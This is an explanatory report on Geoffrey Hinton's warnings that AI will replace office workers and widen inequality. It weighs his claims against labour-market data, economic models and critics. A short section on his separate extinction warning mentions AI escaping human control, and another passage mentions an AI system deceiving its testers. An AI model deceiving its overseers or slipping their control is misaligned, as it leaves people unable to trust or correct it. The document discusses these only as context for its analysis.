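# Geoffrey Hinton's warnings that AI will enrich a few and impoverish many

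## What Hinton has said about AI and inequality since 2023

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and one of the inventors of modern artificial intelligence. He works on artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. In 1986 he co-wrote the paper that popularised backpropagation, the method engineers still use to train such networks. In 2012 he and two students built AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success won over much of the field to neural networks. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. People therefore listen when he talks about what AI can do, but he is not an economist. His first degree was in experimental psychology and his doctorate was in AI. *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked…* (Royle, 2023)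 reports that he told the Guardian in May 2023, "I'm not a policy guy". His expertise bears much more on how fast AI will improve than on wages, profits or elections.

Since 2023, Hinton has warned that in economies organised as they are now, AI will replace workers, enrich company owners and leave many other people worse off. He began with a remark about dull office tasks and later made a broader claim about capitalism.

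### The warning by date

In 2018 Hinton thought that AI would take over more and more routine tasks without making people redundant. Fortune later reported that he had changed his mind and now feared both job losses and a wider wealth gap.

The new view reached a wide audience on 1 May 2023, when the New York Times published an interview about his resignation from Google. Prakash's *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google and says he regrets his…* (2023) quotes him as saying that AI "takes away the drudge work" and "might take away more than that". Both remarks are about tasks rather than money, and the second describes only a possibility. In the same interview, he said he feared that fake images and text would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true. He later explained that he left Google because he was 75 and wanted to retire, and that since he was going anyway, he could talk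 about the risks. Many accounts instead say he left in order to speak freely about such dangers.

Hinton began talking about capitalism within days, at first to explain the competition to develop AI rather than inequality. At a technology conference that week, he said that in a capitalist system nobody could stop Google competing with Microsoft, so companies would go on developing AI whatever the danger. Brown also reports, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, that Hinton said Google had done nothing wrong. He told the Guardian that the law obliges Google to serve its shareholders, which he called "a very different thing" from serving everyone.

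He called himself a "socialist" in this Guardian interview. According to Royle, he objected to "private ownership of the media and of the means of computation", a play on Marx's "means of production". The Decoder (2023) reported the same self-description, but it came from the same interview, so the two reports count as one statement. His later verdict on the capitalist system agrees with politics he had already declared. Support for the verdict therefore has to come from something other than his knowledge of neural networks, though this is no reason to dismiss it.

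In May 2024 Hinton told BBC Newsnight that he was "very worried about AI taking lots of mundane jobs", TechSpot reported. He expected AI to raise productivity and wealth, but thought the gains would go to people who were already rich "and not the people whose jobs get lost" unless governments stepped in. He had advised officials in Downing Street that a universal basic income was a good idea. This is a fixed, regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement.

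Hinton left that condition out of his September 2025 statement to the Financial Times, reproduced in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment and send…* (Ma, 2026). He predicted that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers", causing "massive unemployment" as well as "a huge rise in profits". A small number of people would gain a great deal, he said, while AI would make "most people poorer". He added, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system."

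Hinton's wording had changed since 2023, when he told the New York Times that AI took work away and only "might" take more. In the later interview he said rich people are "going to" use AI to replace workers, and he blamed the economic system. If he is right, making AI safer or more reliable would do nothing for the people who lose their jobs (a more reliable system might replace them sooner), whereas changes to taxation or ownership might help. Yet in the same interview he was unenthusiastic about a basic income, which he had recommended a year earlier, because it would not deal with the loss of dignity.

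Hinton was more careful two months later, in a November 2025 discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University. He said that massive unemployment from AI seemed "very likely to a large number of people", which describes others' beliefs as much as his own forecast. He acknowledged that AI would create new jobs but did not expect nearly as many as it removed. Fore (2026) reports these remarks in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right about the…*, along with an argument that companies spending vast sums on data centres are betting on replacing workers.

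In a short essay for Time in December 2025, *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, Hinton (2025) wrote that AI "will likely replace most jobs that involve mundane, intellectual labor". He argued that this would increase inequality, which would provide "a breeding ground for violent populists". He calls the job losses only likely, but treats inequality and its political effects as certain to follow from them. The essay also explicitly adds politics to his argument. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get…*, reported a nearer-term forecast that Hinton made later that month, that AI would gain the ability to "replace many other jobs" during 2026. This forecast concerns what AI will be able to do, and employers may take much longer to act on it.

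The most recent report of Hinton's views on inequality is TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing…’*, published on 4 November 2026. It quotes him on the danger of "a huge gap between rich and poor" and of lasting damage to society. The "could" that introduces the phrase is the reporter's word, so it is a poor guide to how sure Hinton now is. The change in the claim itself matters more. His September 2025 phrase, "most people poorer", means that the majority lose in absolute terms. A huge gap can open while everyone gains, provided the rich gain much faster, so refuting the earlier claim would not refute the later one.

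### The argument in four steps

Put together from these statements, Hinton's reasoning runs as follows.

1. AI does routine mental work more cheaply than people do. Hinton's phrase for this work is mundane intellectual labour: office and knowledge work such as answering letters or basic legal research. He expects some jobs that require a high level of skill to survive.

2. Too few new jobs appear to replace the old ones. The result is technological unemployment, which is job loss that occurs because machines take over work faster than people find new work. Hinton allows an exception for health care. In a June 2025 interview on the YouTube series Diary of a CEO he reasoned that if AI made doctors five times as efficient, people would simply consume five times as much care for the same price, because patients always want more. Economists call the property he is relying on elasticity of demand,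 or how strongly the quantity people buy responds when the price falls. Where demand is elastic enough, cheaper work means more work and the jobs remain. His second step therefore needs most office work to be unlike medicine.

3. The savings go to the owners of companies. Economists track this with the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers as opposed to owners of capital. Hinton's strongest wording goes further than a falling labour share, since "poorer" implies a fall in real income, which is income measured by what it can buy after allowing for changes in prices. The two can come apart. Suppose national income doubled, with prices steady, while the labour share fell from 60 to 50 per cent. Workers as a group would then receive two-thirds more than before, and owners two and a half times as much.

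4. The wider gap destabilises politics. In the Time essay Hinton moves from inequality to violent populism in a single sentence and gives no mechanism. One candidate is a loss of bargaining power, the ability of workers to win pay or political concessions because others need their labour. People whose work nobody needs cannot threaten to withhold it, and may look for other ways to be heard.

The capitalist system matters mainly at the third step. If AI could perform every routine office task in the country, the first two steps would hold under any form of ownership, but who keeps the savings would depend on law, taxes and who owns the machines. His Newsnight condition about governments is therefore very important, and the Financial Times statement is much harder to defend without it. The third step also doesn't strictly depend on the second, because profits can take a growing share of national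 income while nearly everyone still has a job, if wages grow more slowly than output.

### The separate warning about extinction

Hinton is better known for another fear, that AI more intelligent than people will escape human control. He has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity after such systems arrive at 10 to 20 per cent. He spoke about this often in 2026. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026), a report from Taiwan on his talk at a summit in New York, says he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence within his lifetime and called for developers to give it something like a maternal instinct. Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that in October he responded to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions, and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence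 warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026) reports that when a Channel 4 News journalist asked him the following month whether AI might exterminate mankind, he replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that."

Hinton's economic warning requires only systems that are good enough at ordinary office work and under the full control of the firms that use them. Fortune quotes Hinton dividing the dangers of AI into misuse by bad actors and the risk of AI "itself becoming a bad actor". Mass replacement of workers fits neither category well, because an employer who buys a cheaper service breaks no law and the software does what its makers intended.

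The two warnings also call for different political responses. Hinton told his conference audience in 2023 that "we're all in the same boat" on extinction, and he argued in the Time essay that countries can cooperate on it because their interests coincide. Inequality is different because the people who would gain from replacing workers, whom Hinton names, have every reason to carry on. Evidence for one warning is therefore weak evidence for the other. For example, researchers learn little about wages when an AI system deceives its testers, and they can't tell from a poor year for graduate hiring whether humans can control a superintelligence.

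### How sure he is

Hinton has also said that nobody can know how this will turn out. At Georgetown he compared predicting the future of AI to driving in fog, where the driver sees clearly at 100 yards and nothing at 200. He thought people could see a year or two ahead, but "10 years out, we have no idea what's going to happen". Fore reports that he wanted listeners to be very sceptical of every prediction, including his own. In the Financial Times interview he said that "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly", although in the same interview he made his own claim about what was "actually going to happen".

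Taken literally, the two remarks contradict each other. The difference in time frame explains part of the contradiction. His December 2025 forecast about the coming year falls within the period he says he can foresee. Massive unemployment and the impoverishment of most people are harder to place within that period, since he gave no date for either and both would probably take longer than a year or two.

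A more generous reading is that Hinton is confident that firms will replace workers with cheaper machines when they can, and that owners will keep the savings unless someone makes them share. On this reading, he is unsure about almost everything else, including how capable AI will become and how governments will respond. This fits his Newsnight remarks and the Time essay, where he says the harm could follow "unless we act quickly", and it is probably close to what he believes. But it makes his prediction conditional on nobody changing the rules, and he did not put it that way to the Financial Times.

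Hinton's prediction of "massive unemployment" is also hard to test because he gave no deadline and no figure for how much unemployment would count. By contrast, when he forecast in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists, he gave it five years, so anyone could check the result in 2021.

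## Whether AI will remove more jobs than it creates

Hinton accepts that earlier technologies created new jobs. In the June 2025 Diary of a CEO interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he gave the usual example of bank tellers, many of whom kept their jobs and moved on to more interesting work after banks installed cash machines. But he expects AI to be more like the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which ended digging ditches by hand.

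The machines of the Industrial Revolution made physical strength almost worthless to employers, but people could still earn a living by thinking. Hinton fears that AI will now do the routine thinking as well, and that most people have nothing else to offer employers. He asked what new jobs AI could create, since only highly skilled people would find work that it could not do.

Hinton's example of the ditch-diggers doesn't prove his case, because digging by hand disappeared without causing permanent mass unemployment. His case also depends on the claim that AI will do most of the new jobs as well as the old ones. If a company invents a new kind of office work next year, for example, AI may learn it before many people do. This further claim is about how broad AI's abilities will become, which Hinton knows far more about than labour markets.

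His comparison also leaves out dexterity. Machines replaced human strength long ago, but they are still poor at manual work in tight spaces such as a cramped bathroom. Hinton acknowledges this and has advised people to become plumbers. In an October 2026 interview, he still thought plumbing was a good choice for the next ten years or so, according to a report on the Chinese site Huxiu, and joked that AI would learn to host podcasts first. This is sensible advice for a school-leaver, but millions of office workers couldn't all follow it, because households don't need more plumbing when clerks lose their jobs.

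### The complaint letters

Hinton thinks AI can remove jobs even when it does only part of the work. When his interviewer repeated the saying that a person using AI will take your job, he agreed, and added that many employers would then need far fewer people. His example was his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. She used to spend 25 minutes reading a letter and writing a reply. Now she takes five minutes to scan the letter into a chatbot and check its draft, sometimes asking for changes. She can answer five times as many letters, so Hinton says the health service needs "five times fewer of her".

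Suppose 100 people do this work. If the number of letters is fixed, 20 people are now enough. But when something gets cheaper, customers often buy more of it, and then the employer needs some of the other 80. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, and suppose that the price falls in step with the time, to a fifth of what it was. Customers then buy 5^e times as much, while each worker produces five times as much, so the number of workers is:

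100 × 5^e ÷ 5 = 100 × 5^(e−1)

If a machine saves four-fifths of everyone's time, an employer with 100 workers keeps about 45 of them at an elasticity of 0.5 and all 100 at an elasticity of 1. At 1.5, the employer needs 224 workers.

Hinton's exception for health care and his forecast for other jobs are both claims about the elasticity of demand. His example of the doctors implies an elasticity of exactly 1, at which no doctor loses work, and his remark that there is "almost no limit" to the care people can absorb suggests a higher figure. For most other jobs he assumes a figure below 1, but he offered no measurements, only the judgement that "most jobs, I think, are not like that".

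His niece's job replying to patients' complaints is an unusually favorable example for his argument. The number of complaints depends on how many patients are unhappy, and hardly at all on what a reply costs, so the elasticity is close to zero. Plenty of office work is similar. A company files the same number of tax returns however cheap they become, for example. Legal work may be different, because many people who would like a lawyer can't afford one. Hinton said that paralegals, who assist lawyers, are "not going to be needed for very long", but cheaper legal help could bring in a lot of new clients.

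The formula assumes that the whole saving reaches the customer and that wages are the only cost. If the employer keeps the saving, the price doesn't fall, and 20 workers are enough whatever the elasticity. If wages are half the cost and the rest stays the same, cutting labour time to a fifth lowers the price only to 60 per cent of its old level, and far fewer jobs remain.

| Elasticity of demand | Workers needed if wages are the whole cost | Workers needed if wages are half the cost |
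|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 26 |
| 1 | 100 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 224 | 43 |

In the last column, the elasticity would have to be above 3 for all 100 people to keep their jobs. But the formula covers only one occupation. Customers who save money on one service spend it on others, which supports jobs elsewhere.

The formula's most important unstated assumption is that a person will still spend five minutes on each letter. If the chatbot's drafts no longer need checking, extra demand creates no work for people. Hinton seems to expect this eventually, since he also said that for mundane intellectual labour AI is "just going to replace everybody". His exception for health care would then last only until AI could do a doctor's whole job.

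### His forecast about radiologists

Hinton's best-known forecast about a particular job was wrong. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that he allowed ten years at most, so even the longer deadline has passed.

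Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10 per cent over the decade and that there was still a "huge shortage". The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the 2025 average at $571,000.

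Yet AI soon began to beat radiologists at some tasks. Works in Progress describes CheXNet, a 2017 program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. But such programs usually looked for one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a different hospital. The law and insurance also protected radiologists' jobs. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and many malpractice policies don't cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

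Radiologists also do much more than read scans, which took up only 36 per cent of their time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. One reader of the article objected that the study's working day included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures, so the share must be higher for a radiologist who mainly reads images. The objection is fair, but it still leaves a good deal of other work.

Demand for medical imaging was also elastic. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27 per cent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans within a year. Doctors responded by ordering more scans. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008.

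This history counts against what Hinton said in 2016 but fits what he said in 2025, when he exempted health care because demand for it is so elastic. It is weaker evidence about office work, where demand may be fixed and the law seldom requires a licensed person to sign the result. Works in Progress cites content moderation as a contrasting case, in which machines make 94 per cent of the decisions on Facebook and 98 per cent on Instagram.

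Hinton admitted the mistake in May 2025, telling the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He also said he was wrong about the timing "but not the direction", in the words of AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects doctors and AI to read most scans together. According to The New Republic, he has also predicted that AI will match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. His correction is only partly convincing, because his advice to stop training radiologists applied to the whole job, and a hospital that had followed it would now be short of staff.

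Jensen Huang went much further, saying of Hinton on a New York Times podcast in September 2026, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." Hinton's published reply, as Constantin reports it, concerned the risk of extinction, so it doesn't answer the charge about jobs. He said that he was pointing to a serious danger rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, had made a better argument earlier in the year, that people who forecast the end of radiology had confused the task of reading scans with a radiologist's whole job.

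### What happened in 2026

Hinton's forecast that AI would become able to replace many more jobs during 2026 allows a more recent check on Huang's "all". He made it on CNN, where he said that AI could already replace people in call centres. According to Ma, he reasoned that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. He said that within a few years it would handle month-long software projects, which would then need very few people.

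He was right about the capabilities but too cautious about the pace. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the tasks AI could complete, mainly in software, was doubling faster, about every 3.6 months. By then, public models could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

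Results on paid work improved even more sharply. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI systems real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best system met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, while two other leading models scored about 21 per cent. The projects have a clear brief and a finished product that a client can judge, which makes them easier to hand over to AI than most jobs. An employer would also need someone to find and fix the majority that fail. Even so, such a large rise in about a year makes it hard to argue that AI can't do the work.

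HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) that unemployment was 4.0 per cent and that hiring had stalled. A loss of 6,000 jobs is tiny in a workforce of well over 100 million, and one month's figure is weak evidence of the cause. But the "massive unemployment" Hinton warned of had not arrived.

To try to isolate AI's part in job losses, economists at Goldman Sachs counted the job cuts that companies blamed on AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers ordinarily lay off more than a million people a month. The monthly number did not climb steadily. Fortune (2026) gives about 21,900 for April 2026, the highest month up to then, while *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026)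 gives only about 1,200 for October.

The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI when its real problem is poor sales. It could also be too low, because a company can cut jobs without announcing layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

Goldman also estimates that data-centre building has added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend. This estimate of extra employment isn't comparable with the tally of job cuts announced by companies, so the difference of 111,000 isn't the number of jobs AI has created on balance. A graphic designer who loses a job can't easily become an electrician, and most of the building jobs will end when the data centres are finished. According to Fortune, the American Edge Project expects the boom to produce about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent ones.

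In a separate analysis, Goldman Sachs analysts tried to count jobs that were never created as well as announced cuts. They estimate that AI reduced US job growth by roughly 16,000 a month over a year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. They think the true effect is probably smaller, because their method doesn't fully count data-centre hiring. If they are right, AI has so far removed slightly more US jobs than it has created, a far smaller net loss than Hinton expects.

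Goldman's economists nevertheless expect larger losses later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports a finding by the bank's Joseph Briggs that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, quotes the bank's forecast that a "low-hire, low-fire" job market will last through 2027, with AI having "a larger impact in subsequent years". A year with few layoffs can't refute a forecast of delayed layoffs, but the next recession would test it. If companies cut office staff and don't rehire them in the recovery, Hinton's case will be much stronger.

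### Young workers

The best evidence for Hinton so far concerns people companies never hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, updated a study they first released in August 2025. They used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far AI could do their tasks, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

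The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

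The details fit Hinton's account fairly well. Companies mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them, which helps to explain why layoff figures stayed low. Employment fell mainly in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them, and held steady or rose where they use it as a helper. Young workers' employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, work that is close to what Hinton means by mundane intellectual labour.

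The same data also give some support to his critics. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the sampled firms fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. Employment in every older age group did better.

How much of the employment gap for young workers AI caused is uncertain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, call their results descriptive and list three problems: the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The gap remains when they control for exposure to higher interest rates, the obvious alternative explanation, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also remains when they exclude technology firms.

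The original headline figure, a 13 per cent decline, came from a calculation that allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring. After the researchers improved their data, results of this kind still pointed the same way but depended more on the exact method, and the researchers now emphasise the simpler comparison. The 19 per cent figure is good evidence that young people in exposed jobs have fallen behind, but much weaker evidence of how many jobs they lost to AI.

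### How quickly employers change

AI became far more capable in 2026, but employment changed very little. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In radiology, for example, AI could read some scans well years ago, but hospitals, insurers and regulators still haven't reorganised around it.

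The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is a serious objection to Hinton, because technological unemployment depends on how fast jobs disappear. If an office cuts its staff to a fifth over 15 years, many of the workers it no longer needs will have retired or found other work in the meantime, but if it does so in two years, most of them will be looking for jobs at once.

When organisations change slowly, existing staff are better protected than newcomers. A company has to redesign its work before it can safely dismiss experienced staff, but it can cancel next year's graduate recruitment with little planning. That would produce the pattern in the payroll data, and the pattern could continue for years without a wave of layoffs.

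Even if AI's effects on jobs are delayed, it is unclear whether there will be enough other work in the end. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap lasts, people who lose routine work could move into jobs that depend on judgement, as some bank tellers did after cash machines were introduced. Hinton expects AI to close the gap and thinks even creative work will be safe only "for a while".

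## Who receives the money that automation saves

Suppose an insurance company pays 100 clerks $50,000 each, or $5 million a year in total. It buys software for $1 million a year and keeps 20 clerks, so the same work now costs $2 million. At first the company keeps the other $3 million as profit, because its customers still pay the old price.

Others may then take some of the savings. If rival insurers buy the same software and cut their premiums, the company has to cut its own, and the money goes to customers. The government can tax the savings. The remaining clerks can ask for a rise, though they have little bargaining power when software has just replaced most of their colleagues. The software's supplier can also charge more, which moves money from one group of owners to another. Hinton's third step holds only if owners keep most of the savings despite competition, taxes and bargaining.

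### The argument from investment

Hinton infers what companies intend from how much they spend. At Georgetown in November 2025, he asked where they would find "the roughly trillion dollars" they were investing in data centres and chips. He answered that a main source would be selling AI that does workers' jobs much more cheaply, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025). He also conceded that companies "can get subscription fees", according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper.

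He had been more definite a few weeks earlier. When Bloomberg asked him whether the investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he replied, "I believe that it can't." *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025) reports that analysts expected Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon to raise their combined capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion in a year, and that OpenAI had just announced infrastructure deals worth $1 trillion.

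This is good evidence that investors hope to replace some workers, but Hinton's "can't" is too strong. Employers also pay for tools that help their staff produce more. Hinton told Bloomberg that AI could do "tremendous good" in health care and education, and people would presumably pay for those uses too.

AI companies could earn back a trillion dollars without causing massive unemployment. If they had to recover the money over five years, or $200 billion a year, and charged a fifth of the wages their software replaced, they would need to replace $1 trillion of wages a year. That is less than a tenth of the well over $10 trillion that American employers pay each year, and the companies sell to the whole world. Running costs, profits and further investment would raise the amount of wages they needed to replace.

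Investors can also lose money. Fore cites an estimate by the bank HSBC that OpenAI would not make a profit until at least 2030 and might need more than $207 billion to support its growth. Even if the investments succeed, AI companies won't necessarily keep the savings from automation. If they compete hard on price, most of the savings will go to the employers who buy the software, or to those employers' customers.

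### A wider gap and lower incomes

Hinton claims that the gap between rich and poor will widen and that most people will become poorer. The first claim requires much less to come true than the second, because the gap can widen even while workers' incomes rise. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If AI raises output to 130 and the labour share falls to 50 per cent, each group receives 65. Workers' income has then risen by 8 per cent and owners' by 63 per cent.

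Workers as a group lose only if their share falls below 60/130, or about 46 per cent. In general, if the labour share starts at *s* and output grows by a fraction *g*, workers lose when their share falls below *s* / (1 + *g*). Starting from 60 per cent, the thresholds are:

| Growth in output | Labour share below which workers lose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5% |
| 30% | 46.2% |
| 50% | 40.0% |
| 100% | 30.0% |

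The more AI adds to output, the further the labour share has to fall before workers are worse off. Workers therefore have most to fear from software that is just good enough to replace them but adds little to output. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

Many workers can lose income even when the average rises, however. Suppose the workers in the example are 100 people who each earned $60,000, and their total income rises from $6 million to $6.5 million. If ten of them lose their jobs and earn nothing, the other 90 can still average about $72,000. Most workers could even lose income. If 51 of them drop to $40,000, the other 49 average about $91,000. Hinton's warning of "most people poorer" could therefore come true while workers' total income rose, but only if AI pushed workers' incomes far apart.

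Some early evidence points against Hinton's warning. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a governor of the US Federal Reserve, describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses. With AI, they took 40 per cent less time and the quality rose by 18 per cent. Those who had done worst without AI improved most. But the experiment did not measure pay. If AI lets a beginner match an expert, an employer might raise the beginner's pay or cut the expert's.

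### Baker's reply to Hinton

Dean Baker, an economist and co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), replied to Hinton on 1 May 2023, the day the New York Times published its interview with him. Baker argued in CEPR's *Google AI Expert Warns of Massive Uptick in Productivity Growth* (2023) that if AI took away as much work as Hinton warned it might, each remaining worker would produce far more. Costs would then fall sharply, he wrote, which would hold down inflation, and the country could easily support a growing number of pensioners.

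Baker is right that a richer country can afford more, but the funding for pensions, his example, depends on who gets the money. Social Security, the US public pension scheme, relies mainly on a tax on wages. In the worked example, output rises by 30 per cent but wages by only 8 per cent, so at an unchanged rate the tax would bring in about 8 per cent more. Congress would have to tax profits as well to give pensioners their full share of the growth.

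Baker also argues that any inequality would come from rules such as patents, copyright and enforceable non-disclosure agreements. "Imagine all Microsoft software was free," he wrote. "How rich is Bill Gates?" Like Baker, Hinton doesn't blame the technology. He told the Financial Times that the fault lay with the capitalist system and told Bloomberg that the problem was "how we organize society". But Baker's diagnosis is more useful than Hinton's because he blames particular laws, which a legislature could change without abolishing private companies.

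It is also incomplete. If the insurance company's software were free, the company would save $4 million instead of $3 million, and 80 clerks would still lose their jobs. Free software would make AI companies less profitable, but the owners of scarce chips and data centres could still charge for their use. Baker thought it "almost impossible to imagine" that AI would lead to inequality without such restrictions. That is hard to accept because most people own little capital of any kind.

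### Whether savings reach customers as lower prices

Baker also wrote that prices have generally followed costs. If he is right, the insurer's $3 million soon goes to its customers, and owners don't get much richer. Barr describes how this could happen across the economy if competition turns AI into a cheap commodity. Start-ups would then have the same tools as the largest companies, and consumers and workers would share the gains.

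Barr explains how a few firms could dominate the AI market and keep most of the returns. The companies with the most data and computing power build the best models, then use those models to help develop the next ones. He presents this as one of two possible outcomes and does not predict which will happen.

Hinton accepts that savings can reach customers, at least in medicine, but his forecast of "a huge rise in profits" can be right only if this is unusual. Recent profits support his forecast. The September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labour costs per unit of output at US corporations outside finance rose by only 0.4 per cent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while their profits per unit rose by 17.8 per cent. Michael Gapen of the bank Morgan Stanley found that these companies' profits rose by $400.9 billion in the quarter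 (Fortune, 2026). Profits reached 15.2 per cent of the value the companies added, close to the highest level since the Second World War.

Companies evidently did not pass everything on to their customers. But Fortune attributes the jump to companies' power to raise prices rather than to productivity gains from AI. The figures therefore show that competition was weak in 2026, not that companies were keeping savings from AI.

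Lower prices would also do little to compensate the people who lose their jobs. If the insurer has 100,000 customers and passes on all $3 million, each customer saves $30 a year, while each dismissed clerk loses $50,000. Strong competition would make it much less likely that most people become poorer, but it would barely reduce the clerks' losses.

### Whether firms need customers with wages

Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, writes in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026) that people in the AI business have no answer when he asks who will buy their products once AI has destroyed millions of jobs. Hinton made the same point at Georgetown, where he said that billionaires such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg hadn't "thought through" the fact that unpaid workers can't buy anything (Landymore, *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society*).

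One possible objection to Hinton's forecast is that companies might stop replacing workers before they ruined their own market, if they understood that laid-off workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether companies would stop. In the model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts all firms equally.

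Suppose ten firms compete, and each can replace a worker who earns $50,000 with software that costs $40,000. The worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay from a new job or from benefits, and used to spend half of any income on these firms' products. Replacing the worker then does the following:

- It saves the firm $10,000.
- It reduces the ten firms' combined sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000, or $17,500.
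- The firm's own part of the lost sales is a tenth of that, or $1,750.

The firm gains $8,250 and its nine rivals lose a combined $15,750. Every firm faces the same choice, so they all replace their workers, and together they lose $7,500 for each worker replaced. They do this even if they foresee the result perfectly, because a firm that held back would still suffer from its rivals' layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that more competition makes the problem worse, whereas a monopolist would avoid it. They propose taxing each automated task by the amount of harm done to rivals, here $15,750 per worker.

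If the model is right, firms' need for customers won't stop them from replacing workers. But the model also poses a problem for Hinton's prediction of a huge rise in profits, because in this example profits fall. For profits to rise that much, someone has to replace the workers' spending, and the owners are the most obvious candidates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the damage shrinks when owners spend more of their profits on the same firms' products. It also shrinks if displaced workers quickly find new jobs at similar pay, so the trap depends on Hinton's second step. The model counts money rather than goods, so it understates how much people gain when AI makes things cheaper.

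### When AI lowers wages

Economists have disagreed for two centuries about how machinery affects wages. In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Krugman (2026) recounts that David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machines wouldn't hurt workers, but had changed his mind by 1821.

Modern models specify when each view is right. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI always raises output per worker, but its effect on wages and the labour share depends on how easily employers can replace labour with AI. The labour share falls if replacement is fairly easy, but wages fall only if it is much easier, as when AI can do everything a worker does. With the paper's estimates of realistic values, wages rise while the labour share falls.

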